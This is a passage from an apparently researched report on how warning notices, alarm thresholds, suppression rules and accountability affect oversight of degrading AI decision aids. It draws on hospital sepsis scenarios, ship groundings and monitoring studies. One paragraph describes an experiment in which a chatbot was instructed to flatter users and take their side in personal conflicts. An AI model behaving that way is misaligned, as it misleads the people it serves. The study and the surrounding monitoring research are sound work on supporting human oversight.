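Many AI products carry a permanent notice that the system can make mistakes. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) recorded how 15 people responded to a similar warning while they used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks. A researcher secretly planted flaws in some of the answers. The software scored, from 0 to 1, both how much the user trusted the chatbot and how much trust it deserved. If the user's trust exceeded the deserved trust by more than a set margin (0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task), the software classed the step as over-trust and displayed the message "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." On 26 over-trust steps the user saw only that message, and on 21 of them the user's trust score did not change.

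About 85% of the trust score came from whether the user accepted or rejected the answer. The rest came from the user's ratings of the chatbot's reliability and predictability, their own confidence, and the importance of the task. A user who checked an answer carefully and then accepted it could therefore look like one who had ignored the warning.

The study is also too small to settle whether such warnings work. The researchers did not assign the warnings at random, and an observer judged how much trust the chatbot deserved. Trust scores usually stayed the same, both after planted flaws (16 of 25) and on steps where trust was about right and no warning appeared (19 of 29).

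Stronger evidence comes from *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 2,610 people. Participants discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had told to take the user's side. They saw one of three banners or none, at random. The plainest banner, "This chatbot is AI, not human", had no detectable effect. The second added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

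The second and third banners lowered people's trust in the chatbot by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. They did not reliably change how right people felt they had been or how willing they were to make amends, although the results don't rule out a small effect on how right people felt. A sepsis score is very different from a flattering chatbot, so the result may not carry over directly. But a hospital that tested a warning only by asking nurses how much they trusted the program could wrongly conclude that the warning had worked.

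Jones and colleagues found a similar gap in one of their experiments without feedback. The instructions told students that the assistant might be wrong and to think critically. Students rated an assistant that had been wrong four times as less accurate than one that had been right four times. Yet on a fifth question, which they were unsure about, the two assistants persuaded almost the same share of students (89% and 90%). Every student received the instruction, so the experiment can't show whether it had any effect, but it did not make students noticeably less likely to follow the assistant they had rated as less accurate.

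Some disclaimers make people more cautious without helping them judge when caution is needed. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated numbers from images. The experiment tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that hinted at the answer without stating it. Each reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some cases, but people generally got no better at telling good advice from bad. In some conditions, they became more confident after choosing badly.

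Training can have the same limitation. In a logic experiment with 249 people that Liu reanalysed, a tutorial made people who had misjudged their own ability better at judging it. But when the AI was wrong, those who had taken the tutorial did no better than before.

### Update notices, confidence displays and explanations

A notice that a model has changed doesn't tell people whether it has improved. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied 280 people who corrected the moves of a simple program playing a grid game. After each round, the system chose a new version of the program based on their corrections. Some people received only a notice and had to take the new version. Others watched the old and new versions play side by side and decided which to keep.

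The choice of example made a large difference. When the new version was worse, people who watched both versions on the board they had just corrected chose the better version 42.0% of the time. People who watched them on the board where the versions' scores differed most chose it 72.7% of the time. Both groups were about equally satisfied, so asking users which display they liked would not have revealed the better one.

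These people knew that an update could do harm, and they were playing a game rather than treating patients. Still, the result suggests that a hospital should illustrate a decline with the cases it affects most. The notice could show, for example, two septic cancer patients, with their scores under the old and new versions and the alert threshold. Earlier research that Solomon and colleagues cite found that users often keep trusting a model after an update makes it worse, and that simply announcing an update can help restore trust after a failure. A notice that says only "model updated", without examples, could therefore restore trust that isn't warranted.

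Showing the AI's confidence can help people decide when to follow it. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 people 20 questions each about planning meals for diabetes. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people abandoned a correct answer of their own in 94 of 203 cases. The researchers then tested six aids, with 18 people using each. Showing confidence levels improved accuracy, but the paper's abstract and results disagree about which other aids did.

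Confidence levels are a poor warning of silent degradation, though, because a failing model may remain confident. In the earlier cancer ward example, the model was wrong about half of the new cases it was most confident about, so showing its confidence would have reassured doctors about those patients. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in a randomised experiment that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's. A doctor with good reason to doubt a score might doubt it less after seeing "95% confident" beside it.

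In a study summarised in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, explanations also made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. If a sepsis program misses a case, listing the patient's normal readings to explain the low score could therefore make the score more convincing. The hospital might do better to let the nurse check the readings and see when each was taken.

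### Rewriting a warning for the sepsis program

Suppose the sepsis program normally misses one septic patient in ten, but after a new cancer ward opens on 1 March it starts to miss half of the septic patients there. Reviewers have confirmed this, and they have found no change on the other wards. A hospital might post this notice:

> Sepsis scores may currently be less reliable than usual. Please use your clinical judgment.

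A nurse can't tell from this whether the scores are too high or too low, or which patients are at risk. Most nurses would also say that they use their clinical judgment already. A better version would be:

> Since about 1 March, sepsis alerts have been missing about half of the septic patients on the cancer ward, up from the usual one in ten. Screen every patient on the ward with the paper checklist now and at the start of every shift, before you look at the score. Respond to pages as usual. Alerts on other wards are working normally. The next update will come on Thursday at noon. The sepsis team can answer questions at extension 4410.

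| What the new version adds | Why | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **What has degraded:** alerts are missing patients | Nurses learn that a low score is no reassurance but a page still matters | Reasoning |
| **For which cases:** the cancer ward | Staff can concentrate on the patients at risk | Reasoning, with indirect support from Solomon and colleagues, whose most revealing examples helped people reject bad updates |
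| **Since when:** around 1 March | Staff can recheck patients whom the program has already scored | Reasoning |
| **How badly:** half, compared with one in ten | A large change justifies the extra work | Indirect experiments: students in Jones and colleagues' study resisted a bad assistant once they knew its record, and bigger surprises changed more estimates in Biswas and colleagues' data |
| **What to do now:** screen with the checklist before looking at the score | Nurses don't have to work out a response during a busy shift | Mostly reasoning; the simulator results suggest that people often cope once they know what has failed |
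| **What still works:** pages, and alerts on other wards | Nurses are less likely to dismiss good alerts | Reasoning |
| **When the next update is due, and whom to ask** | Nobody has to guess whether the warning still applies | Reasoning |

None of these experiments compared a complete message of this kind with a vague one. The new version fills gaps in the old one, which is a good reason to test it but doesn't prove that it works.

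The instruction to screen before looking at the score has the most direct support, but it also has a drawback. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* studied people who decided whether two faces matched before they saw the AI's advice. They were considerably sceptical of advice that contradicted them. They felt more confident when they rightly rejected it than when they made a mistake, but no more confident when they rightly accepted it. Scepticism about low scores is useful on the cancer ward, but on a ward where the program works well, the same instruction could lead nurses to ignore alerts that would have corrected their mistakes.

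The hospital should describe the size of the problem only as precisely as the evidence allows. If reviewers find that the program missed 20 of 40 septic cancer patients, the true share missed could reasonably be from 35% to 65%. "About half" is fair, but "50.0%" would suggest more precision than the review has. The hospital should not say that other wards are unaffected unless someone has checked them.

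Sometimes the hospital knows that something has changed but not what. Waiting until the notice is complete would use up the few days it has to respond. It could instead send a provisional one:

> Since Monday, the sepsis program has sent about 50 pages a day instead of 60. We don't yet know why. Screen all patients with the paper checklist at the start of each shift until we update you on Wednesday at noon.

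The warning also needs to appear where nurses will see it. When the program misses a patient, it sends no page, so the nurse may have no reason to open the sepsis screen and see a notice there. The hospital should page the warning to the nurse in charge and print it on the handover sheet for the next shift.

### Testing a warning with planted failures

A planted failure is a fault that testers introduce to see how people respond. The instructors in the ship simulator did this by cutting off the satellite signal. A hospital can do it safely with simulated patients based on old records, but nobody should suppress real alerts to see whether nurses notice.

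Liu recommends deciding six things before such a test: the outcome people should be able to maintain, how well they do before the failure, what the failure will be, how long to watch them, what to record about how they use the advice, and how to measure what happens when the AI is right. The last matters because a warning that made people ignore the AI completely would do very well in a test with only wrong advice.

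Suppose the hospital recruits 120 nurses and assigns 40 at random to each of three groups, with no warning, the vague one or the new one. Each nurse works through 40 simulated patients. Ten are septic cancer patients whose alerts the testers have suppressed, ten are septic patients on other wards with correct alerts, and 20 don't have sepsis. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

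| Measure | No warning | Vague warning | New warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses who could say which alerts were failing | 10% | 30% | 85% |
| Typical time to notice | Most never did | Most never did | 4 minutes |
| Missed septic patients for whom the nurse called a doctor | 20% | 25% | 60% |
| Correct alerts that the nurse dismissed | 5% | 15% | 6% |
| Patients without sepsis for whom the nurse called a doctor | 5% | 9% | 12% |

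In this example, the vague warning triples the share of nurses who notice the failure but hardly helps the missed patients. It also makes nurses dismiss three times as many correct alerts. The new warning helps far more patients but leads to some unnecessary calls. A test that measured only whether nurses noticed the failure would have made the vague warning look fairly useful.

The typical time to notice should include everyone in the group. If 12 of 40 nurses notice after an average of three minutes and the other 28 never do, that average describes only the 12 who noticed. The hospital can instead report the median, counting anyone who never noticed as slower than everyone who did, which in this example gives a median of "never noticed".

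Testers also need to know how nurses would judge the same patients without the program. In data from 258 people who planned trips with an AI's help, Liu found that final accuracy after wrong advice ranged from about 21% to 72% across versions of the task. Accuracy had varied in much the same way before people saw the advice, and averaged 47.3% before and 45.7% after, so most of the variation came from the difficulty of the task. The final scores alone would have made people seem far more vulnerable to bad advice in some versions than in others.

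Asking every nurse to record a judgment first would provide that baseline, but it could change the result, because people who have already decided are more sceptical of advice that contradicts them. The hospital could instead ask a separate group of nurses to judge the patients without seeing any scores.

A test with few nurses can reliably detect only large differences between warnings. If 50% of nurses notice a failure with one warning and 80% notice it with another, the test needs about 40 nurses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the figures are 50% and 60%, it needs nearly 400 in each group.

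Nurses are also likely to be more alert than usual during a test because they know someone is watching. A warning that fails in the test will probably fail on the ward too, but passing doesn't guarantee that it will work at four in the morning. The hospital can make the test more realistic by planting the failure late in a long session, among other work, and by asking the nurses who take over whether they know about the failure. It should use a different failure the next time it tests the same people. The officers' success on their second attempt shows that planted failures can be good training, but testing people who have already seen a failure doesn't show whether a newcomer would notice it.

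### When a warning lowers trust in sound advice

A serious objection to warnings is that they may lead people to ignore advice that is still good. Liu reanalysed two studies in which people made 24 judgments, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answers. The advice was wrong in five cases. In one study, 244 non-experts judged works of art. In the other, 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology judged skin conditions.

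| | Art, non-experts | Dermatology, professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing wrong advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Correct after seeing wrong advice | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| Corrected their own mistake after seeing right advice | 30.6% | 10.0% |

Wrong advice misled the dermatology professionals less than the art judges, but right advice also helped them less often. The tasks differed, so experience may not be the reason. In the art study, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. These results don't come from testing a warning, but they suggest that a warning could lead professionals who already reject most corrections to reject even more of them.

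How much that matters depends on how many sound alerts the program still produces. In the earlier example, the hospital has 20 septic patients a day. The program correctly flags about 16.4 of them and misses two on the cancer ward. If nurses on the wards behaved as they did in the invented test, each warning would have these effects:

| | Extra cancer patients caught per day | Correct alerts newly dismissed per day | Net effect |
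|---|---|---|---|
| **Vague warning** | 2 × 5% = 0.1 | 16.4 × 10% = 1.64 | 1.54 fewer patients caught |
| **New warning** | 2 × 40% = 0.8 | 16.4 × 1% = 0.16 | 0.64 more patients caught |

The vague warning would do more harm than saying nothing, because it applies to every alert in the hospital when only a few patients are affected. The objection is therefore strong against vague warnings, and a good reason to name the affected cases and say what still works. It is weaker against a warning that covers only the cancer ward, where low scores do deserve less trust. If the program were failing on every ward, staff throughout the hospital would be right to trust it less.

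A warning should also end when the problem does. If it stays up after the repair, nurses learn to ignore the next one and doubt a program that works again. When the hospital lifts the warning, it should give evidence that the program works, for example that it flagged 36 of the last 40 septic patients on the cancer ward. A message that the program "has been updated" would give nurses no way to judge whether to trust it.

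If a well-written warning still fails the test, the hospital should do more than make it longer or louder. It could stop showing scores for cancer patients until the program is fixed, and have the ward screen all of them by hand. This would also remove the scores that still catch half of the ward's cases, so the hospital should first check that it has enough staff for the screening.

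## Keeping alarms from being ignored or switched off

Even a well-written warning fails if its recipients have learned to dismiss warnings. People who hear too many alarms that don't matter start to ignore or silence them, a habit called alarm fatigue. It helps explain why crews sailed with the alarms on their electronic charts silenced, and it could also affect staff at a hospital that monitors dozens of AI tools.

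### Why crews silenced their charts

After several groundings involving silenced alarms, British and Danish investigators (MAIB and DMAIB) wanted to know whether crews elsewhere also silenced theirs. Between February and July 2018, they carried out interviews and observations in European waters for the study described earlier. In the Department for Transport's *MAIB and DMAIB Report* (2021), the heads of the two agencies said that frequent false alarms had eroded confidence and that "most operators disabled the alarms or ignored alerts". The study was qualitative, so "most" is their judgment rather than a measured rate.

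The number of alerts annoyed users more than anything else about the system. One cause of the alerts was that charts had too few depth lines, which can leave a usable channel on the unsafe side of the safety contour. According to Maritime Cyprus, a shipping news site that reprinted the study's findings, some crews used workarounds from recognised guidance, some disabled the alarm, and others ignored the safety contour altogether.

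Some alarms, including those for certain isolated dangers, went off whatever values the crew entered. Officers had to work through complex menus to adjust the rest. A ferry's third officer looked for "guard zone" in the manual but couldn't find it because the manual called it "lookahead". Officers were also reluctant to change values during a voyage because they weren't sure what else would change. Their worry was reasonable, since on Muros a display setting could block an alarm. Some companies prescribed the settings in their safety manuals, which helped officers who didn't know the system well, but the prescribed values didn't always suit the waters the ship was in.

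DMAIB reports that some crews coped by disabling or silencing the alarms, while others left them on and routinely accepted each one without investigating. Both responses remove the distraction but defeat the purpose of the alarm, because crews treat a real danger the same way as a false alarm.

Either habit does less harm in a buoyed channel in good visibility, with a pilot aboard and the bridge team watching the water, than on a coastal passage at night with one officer on watch. Alarms are less frequent on the coastal passage and matter more, so the investigators found it hard to understand why crews still silenced them. One possible explanation is that crews silence the alarm for the harbour and nothing turns it back on at sea.

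A separate survey suggests that the habit is common at every rank. The Shipowners' Club's *Investigating the effects of bridge alarms* describes a survey that the ship insurer ran in 2017 and 2018 with psychologists at Royal Holloway, University of London. Of the respondents, 45% agreed that crews silenced alarms without investigation because of alarm fatigue. Third officers were the most likely to agree, at 60%, compared with 44% of masters. False alarms were a problem for 89%, and 57% disagreed that alarms used different sounds for different levels of urgency. The club circulated the questionnaire through trade media, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The 45% also counts people who said the practice occurs, so it doesn't show what share of alarms go uninvestigated.

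### Commodore Clipper

The ferry Commodore Clipper sailed with silent alarms because its company allowed this. MAIB's *Grounding and flooding of ro-ro ferry Commodore Clipper* (2015) reports that on 14 July 2014 the ferry struck two granite pinnacles at about 18 knots on its way into St Peter Port, Guernsey. The rock tore open the hull, and seawater flooded spaces in the double bottom.

MAIB (2015) traces the silent alarms to complaints from masters. The flag state, the country where the ship was registered, had approved ECDIS as the ferry's main means of navigation in August 2013. The alarms then sounded so often that crews across the fleet found them a significant distraction. The company, Condor Marine Services, judged that its ships would be safer with the sound off and let crews disable it. It did not tell the flag state, although international rules require an audible alarm. Inspectors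 missed the disabled sound in four inspections of the ferry over the following months.

The cross-track alarm showed on the screen from 1504 until the ship ran aground more than ten minutes later, but nobody responded. An audible alarm might not have changed that, because the master already knew he was left of his track. He did not know how little safe water he had there, and MAIB blames the grounding mainly on poor planning.

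Better settings would not have produced a useful alarm either. Allowing for the ship's draught, the clearance the company required, squat and the tide, the crew needed a charted depth of more than

5.0 + 1.0 + 1.2 − 0.9 = 6.3 m

The next charted depth contour was at 10 m, and using it as the safety contour would have made the whole channel look impassable. The look-ahead zone was off. Even at its narrowest setting, 200 yards, it would have set off the alarm with the ship exactly on its intended track, because there were only about 50 yards of safe water to the left.

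The ship shuddered violently on impact, but no alarms sounded and the engines and steering worked normally, so the master concluded that fishing gear had caught in the propellers. The crew did not immediately look for damage, and the harbour authority heard nothing for more than two hours.

### How many alarms are real

Whether people can trust an alarm depends on how often the problem occurs as well as on how good the detector is. Suppose a hospital group runs 50 decision aids and checks each one daily for signs of degradation. Each check has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. Each aid has one real degradation a year, and the checks detect 90% of them. In a year, that gives

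true alarms = 50 × 0.90 = 45

false alarms = 50 × 365 × 0.01 ≈ 183

Only about one alarm in five is real. The detector makes few mistakes, but each year it has 18,250 chances to raise a false alarm and only 50 to raise a true one. If the aids were more reliable and each degraded once in five years, there would be nine true alarms a year and still about 183 false ones, so about one in 21 would be real.

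The group can move the alarm threshold or add a second check. The figures below assume that the measurement varies from day to day along a bell curve and that every degradation shifts it by the same amount. The original threshold is then 2.3 standard deviations from normal.

| Arrangement | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 45 | 183 | 20% |
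| More sensitive threshold (2 standard deviations) | 47 | 415 | 10% |
| Less sensitive threshold (3 standard deviations) | 36 | 25 | 60% |
| Original threshold, then a second check that confirms 90% of true alarms and 10% of false ones | 41 | 18 | 69% |
| Original threshold, then a second check that confirms 90% of true alarms and 50% of false ones | 41 | 91 | 31% |

The less sensitive threshold misses nine more degradations than the original, but staff may still find more with it in practice. If they investigate all 61 of its alarms, they find 36 degradations. With the original threshold, they would have to investigate about 81% of 228 alarms to find as many. If alarm fatigue leads them to investigate only half of those alarms, they find about 23.

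The table also counts only one chance to detect each degradation, but one that lasts can still be detected the next day. With the less sensitive threshold, the chance of detection is 73% on the first day and 93% by the second, so that threshold may mainly delay detection by a day or so. This holds only if each day brings fresh data. A monitor that averages the past 30 days uses almost the same data from one day to the next, so a second day adds little to the chance of detection.

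A second check also has to be unaffected by whatever caused the false alarm. Suppose the sepsis program sends fewer pages over a holiday because the hospital has fewer patients, and the drop sets off an alarm. The number of high scores would fall for the same reason, so checking it would wrongly confirm the alarm. It would be better to check the number of pages per 100 patients, which would stay about the same and show that the alarm was false.

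### What reduced the number of alarms

To reduce unnecessary sound, the International Hydrographic Organization, which sets the display rules for electronic charts, narrowed the conditions that trigger an audible alarm in rules that took effect in 2017. According to ADMIRALTY (2026), the chart brand of the UK Hydrographic Office, the safety contour is now the main automatic trigger of audible alarms for dangers ahead of the ship, while many other hazards are only highlighted silently.

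Separate rules for bridge alerts set four priorities, each with its own signal. An emergency alarm, such as one for fire, flashes red and sounds continuously. An alarm flashes red and sounds three short signals every 7 to 10 seconds. A warning flashes orange and sounds at intervals of 15 seconds to five minutes, and a caution is yellow and silent.

These changes are sensible, but there is little evidence that they reduced alarms. ADMIRALTY doesn't give alarm counts from before and after the changes. The British and Danish investigators collected their data in 2018, when the new display rules were already in force, and users still complained mostly about the number of alerts. ADMIRALTY also cites recent assessments by NorthStandard in which half of crew members struggled to tell high-priority alarms from general alerts.

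MarineLink's *Alarm Fatigue Taskforce Established* (2024) reports that Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships, found that the number of bridge alarms per hour in open sea had nearly tripled in almost two decades. NAFSGreen's *Alarms on ships must be rationalised to support crew welfare* adds that the increase was 70% in coastal waters and 6% in confined waters. These figures cover all bridge equipment, so ECDIS alarms may have decreased while alarms from other systems increased by more.

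The S-100 standard includes S-101, a chart format with more detailed data. ADMIRALTY expects it to help ECDIS distinguish hazards that threaten a ship of a given draught from those that are only nearby. That would address the problem in Commodore Clipper's channel, but it is still a forecast.

Ordinary repairs produced the clearest reductions in alarms. Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) analysed more than 40 million alarm events on 11 ships. MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the ships met a recommended benchmark of under 30 alarms an hour. The highest peak was 4,691 alarms in ten minutes. On one cruise ship, engineers cut the total by almost half in six months by correcting valve installations, replacing faulty sensors and tuning existing systems. The ten most frequent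 alarms accounted for nearly 40% of the load, so a team can start with those. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* describes another cruise ship where the same approach could cut alarms by 32% in the first seven days.

Repairs of this kind deal mainly with machinery alarms and can't add missing depth lines to a chart. But they show that a crew can have far fewer alarms without anyone switching off a working one.

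### Rules for suppressing an alarm

Even a good alarm system needs a way to silence an alarm temporarily, for example while an engineer replaces a sensor. Factories and refineries have detailed rules for this. Two closely related standards, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, cover alarms in the process industries, and Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) explains how to follow them. Siemens sells alarm software, so it has an interest in promoting the standards.

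ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response, so there should be no alarm if the operator doesn't need to do anything. For nuisance alarms, the standard recommends shelving, which hides an alarm for a preset time and then restores it automatically. Operators do the shelving, and the system must list all shelved alarms. Siemens's software also prompts the operator to enter a reason, which the company says meets IEC 62682's requirements for traceability. If a technician takes an alarm out of service for repair or testing, the plant must document why and give details of any interim alarm.

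Norwegian guidance distinguishes between filtering, suppressing and shelving alarms. In *Alarm system design*, filtering makes an alarm unavailable throughout the system. Suppression removes an irrelevant alarm from the main displays but leaves its status visible in more detailed ones. Both are automatic, whereas shelving is manual, and *Principles for alarm systems design* shows shelved alarms in a separate list. Operators can still find a suppressed or shelved alarm that turns out to have been right, but not a filtered one.

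IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for medical alarms, distinguishes a timed pause from an "off" state that lasts indefinitely, and has a different symbol for each. A nurse who comes on shift can then see whether the sound will return by itself.

US law requires regular reviews. eCFR's *Control room management*, the federal rule for pipelines that carry hazardous liquids, applies to operators who control a pipeline from a control room. Paragraph (e) requires a written alarm management plan, under which the operator must:

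- identify, at least once each calendar month, safety-related points with inhibited alarms, false alarms, or manual values that have stayed in place longer than the work required
- verify alarm settings and descriptions whenever someone calibrates or changes the instruments, and at least once a year
- review the plan, and check that controllers have time to analyse and react to alarms, at least once a year
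- correct any deficiencies these checks reveal.

The yearly checks can be no more than 15 months apart, but the monthly checks have no such limit. An operator could comply by checking on 1 March and 30 April, 60 days apart. Paragraph (e) also sets no expiry for an inhibited alarm and doesn't require the name of the person who inhibited it, so the monthly check is the main protection.

Together, these sources suggest five conditions for suppressing an alarm, and the ship accidents show why each matters:

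| Condition | Example from a standard, rule or product | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible status** | A list of shelved alarms (ISA-18.2) | Nobody on CSL Thames questioned the missing sound |
| **A named person** | A log of who shelved each alarm, as in WinCC OA's *Alarm shelving and suppression*, a software manual | MAIB could not establish who had disabled the sound on Muros |
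| **A reason** | A written explanation for taking an alarm out of service (ISA-18.2) | Nobody knew when or why the ECDIS on CSL Thames had lost its connection to the bridge alarms |
| **An expiry** | Automatic return after a preset time (ISA-18.2) | Condor's ships silenced alarms that distracted them near port, and the silence continued at sea |
| **A review** | A monthly search for inhibited alarms (US pipeline rule) | Four inspections of Commodore Clipper missed the silent ECDIS |

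A reason and a named decision-maker are not enough. Condor had a reason, and its managers knew who had made the decision. An automatic expiry would have made each crew decide again on every voyage, and a visible notice could have alerted the inspectors to the decision.

### Alarms that nobody can switch off

A simpler rule would be to prevent users from disabling safety alarms. The case for this is strongest when one person is on watch, because a tired or distracted officer is the most likely to want silence and most needs the alarm. In the accidents MAIB had investigated before Commodore Clipper's, crews had silenced bridge alarms outside pilotage waters, often with a lone officer on watch. Users may also not know enough to judge which alarms they can safely do without.

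Banning people from disabling an alarm doesn't keep it working if they badly want it to stop. MarineLink reports that crews overwhelmed by alarms silence them without acknowledging them or physically bypass the circuits. Condor disabled the alarm sound on ECDIS even though international rules already required it. Ships must also carry a bridge watch alarm to check that the officer is awake, yet 24% of respondents to the Shipowners' Club survey never or seldom switched it on. In MAIB's *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023), 20 of 81 accident investigations involved a disabled watch alarm, a sole watchkeeper at night or in restricted visibility, or both.

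Bypassing an alarm's circuit is more dangerous than silencing it with a button, because the system may still show the alarm as active. Locking settings can also keep a safeguard off, as a password did with the look-ahead settings on Muros.

Some alarms are useful in one situation and a nuisance in another. *An alarming situation*, an article in Seaways, a magazine for ships' officers, argues that alarms should take account of the phase of the voyage. In open sea, leaving the planned route may mean that the ship is drifting into danger. With a pilot aboard, the ship often leaves the route on purpose, so a repeated alarm gives the team no new information. A system could let the team silence the alarm while a pilot is aboard and restore the sound when the pilot leaves.

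Users should usually be able to silence an alarm, but only for a limited time, and with a notice that stays on the screen. An alarm that nobody can switch off makes sense only if false alarms are rare and missing a real one could be catastrophic. Before locking an alarm, designers should measure how often it is false in ordinary use. The look-ahead alarm in Commodore Clipper's channel would have been false too often to lock, because it would have sounded on every correct passage at low tide.

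### Alerts about AI performance

The research on silenced alarms comes from ships, but false alarms add up in the same way for teams that monitor AI. In the earlier example, a hospital that wanted a 95% chance of catching a sudden fall in its sepsis program's sensitivity had to accept nine false alarms a year. With 50 such programs, it would have about 450 a year, more than one a day. If each took two hours to investigate, the team would spend 900 hours a year on them, roughly half of one person's working time.

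The hospital can keep that number down by applying ISA-18.2's definition and alerting someone only when they need to act soon. Three of the alert priorities on ships (alarm, warning and caution) suggest a way to sort the rest:

| Priority | Example from the sepsis program | How staff hear of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | The laboratory link has failed and scores use old blood results | A page now, repeated until someone responds |
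| **Warning** | The program has sent 250 pages in five days instead of 300 | A message to the monitoring team, with a reply due that day |
| **Caution** | The average age of patients has risen | A line in the weekly report |

A change in patients' average age doesn't by itself justify paging anyone, but it could help explain a later fall in accuracy, so the hospital should keep a record of the change even when it sends no alert.

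*Control and monitoring system*, a rule from Norway's petroleum safety regulator, Havtil, sets another useful test: operators at onshore petroleum plants must be able to perceive and respond to alarms within the time needed for safe use. If two analysts can each investigate two alarms a day, a software update that triggers 30 at once will keep them busy for more than a week. The system should group alarms that started at the same time and have the same likely cause, so that the analysts can investigate the update once.

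Muting an alarm during a planned change can hide a real failure. Suppose the laboratory is about to replace its blood analyser, and the monitoring team mutes the alarm for a fall in the number of pages because it expects a few days of odd readings. In the running example, the new analyser is what makes the program miss septic patients, so the alarm would be off when that failure was most likely.

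The mute also has to be short enough to keep extra misses within the hospital's limit. In the earlier example, a sudden decline causes two extra misses a day and the hospital will accept ten in total. A 48-hour mute could use up four of these, and the day the wards need to start manual screening would use two more. The remaining four allow two days to detect the decline after the mute ends. A week-long mute would exceed the limit by itself.

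A record that meets the five conditions might read:

> J. Hall of the monitoring team has muted the sepsis program's "fewer pages" alarm from Tuesday 08:00 to Thursday 08:00 because of a new blood analyser. The daily count continues. Until the mute ends, the laboratory will run 40 samples a day through both the old and new analysers and report any difference to the medical director. J. Hall will review the counts on Thursday morning.

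The notice should appear on the same page as the program's current performance, so nobody mistakes a lack of alarms for a good result. The paired samples matter more than the paperwork because they could reveal the lower readings on the first day.

The hospital should also review each type of alarm every month, recording how many alarms staff investigated, how many were real and how often someone muted them. If staff keep muting the same alarm, the hospital should repair it, change its threshold or remove it. Siemens notes that engineers are often afraid to remove an old alarm because they assume someone added it for a reason. If a database records each alarm's purpose and the response it calls for, engineers can check whether that reason still applies.

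## Assigning who must tell whom

When a monitoring team confirms that a decision aid is failing, the people relying on it may hear nothing, because telling them is nobody's job. The information can fail to get through at any point between the maker and the user. Kaami's owners had warned their fleet about poor chart settings in 2016, but their auditor had no instruction to check for such settings. Anthropic posted its notice about degraded Claude models 35 days after the first fault began.

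In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) calls the problem in hospitals an "accountability vacuum". Agyei means that responsibility for validating, monitoring and correcting clinical AI is often unclear or exists only on paper, not that there is no law.

### A count of silent incidents

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) tried to measure how often monitoring misses AI failures. Bajaj collected 36 incidents from court documents, regulators' filings, academic papers, company reports and the press, and classed 19 (53%) as silent. In these, no monitoring alert fired, and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

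| Type of failure | Incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Infrastructure**, such as an overloaded server | 4 | 0 | 2 hours |
| **Integration**, such as a chatbot using outdated documents | 10 | 4 | 2 days |
| **Safety and compliance**, such as invented legal citations | 13 | 8 | 3 days |
| **Model drift**, such as an unannounced change by the provider | 4 | 2 | 5 days |
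| **Evaluation**, where the tests themselves miss the fault | 5 | 5 | 30 days |

The 53% can't be generalized to all AI failures, because incidents reach courts and newspapers when they have done serious harm. Crashes that engineers fix within an hour and failures that nobody discovers rarely get there, so the true share could be higher or lower. The collection also defines "AI incident" loosely. It includes the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which was conventional software, and a lawyer who filed fictitious cases from ChatGPT without checking them.

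The count also depends on the definitions, because evaluation failures are silent by definition. Without them, it is 14 of 31, or 45%. Bajaj labelled the incidents alone. A second engineer labelled 20 of them and agreed on the type of failure every time, but that agreement doesn't cover whether the failures were silent.

The detection times also conflict with the paper's description of silent failures as those that people discover weeks to months later. Eight of the 13 safety and compliance incidents were silent, so the median for that group should be at least a week or two. It is three days, so the times are rough at best. It is still plausible that server faults are detected fastest, because they trigger ordinary error alerts. The study also counts failures that users complained about as silent, so in some of these cases a user knew before the organisation did.

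### What teams record about live models

Leest and colleagues ran seven focus groups that show more directly where information about a live model is held. The participants worked at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail, and none in health care.

| What teams recorded | Sessions (of 7) |
|---|---|
| Statistics on the model's predictions | 6 |
| Statistics on the data entering the model | 5 |
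| Actions taken on the predictions | 4 |
| Outcomes, such as sales or prevented losses | 4 |
| A map of how data flow from source to model | 2 |
| Versions of the rules that turn predictions into actions | 1 |

These counts cover only what came up in conversation, so a team may have kept records that nobody mentioned. But participants also described gaps between teams. Data engineers commonly tested the tables they supplied and machine-learning engineers monitored the predictions, while business staff often set the rules for acting on them. When something went wrong between one team's work and another's, each team knew part of the explanation. One team spent about two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change in the source data. At another organisation, a filter discarded a quarter of the data for a few months before anyone noticed.

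The missing information often existed already. One participant said their team tracked configuration versions but did not automatically compare them with changes in the model's output. A hospital could close this gap by requiring whoever changes a data source to notify the owner of every model that uses it. The hospital would need a list of which models use which sources, which most of the teams did not have.

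Several teams relied on people outside the team to notice bad output. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one participant said. This works for an absurd product recommendation, which anyone can spot, but not for a sepsis score that is slightly too low.

### Oversight after launch in hospitals

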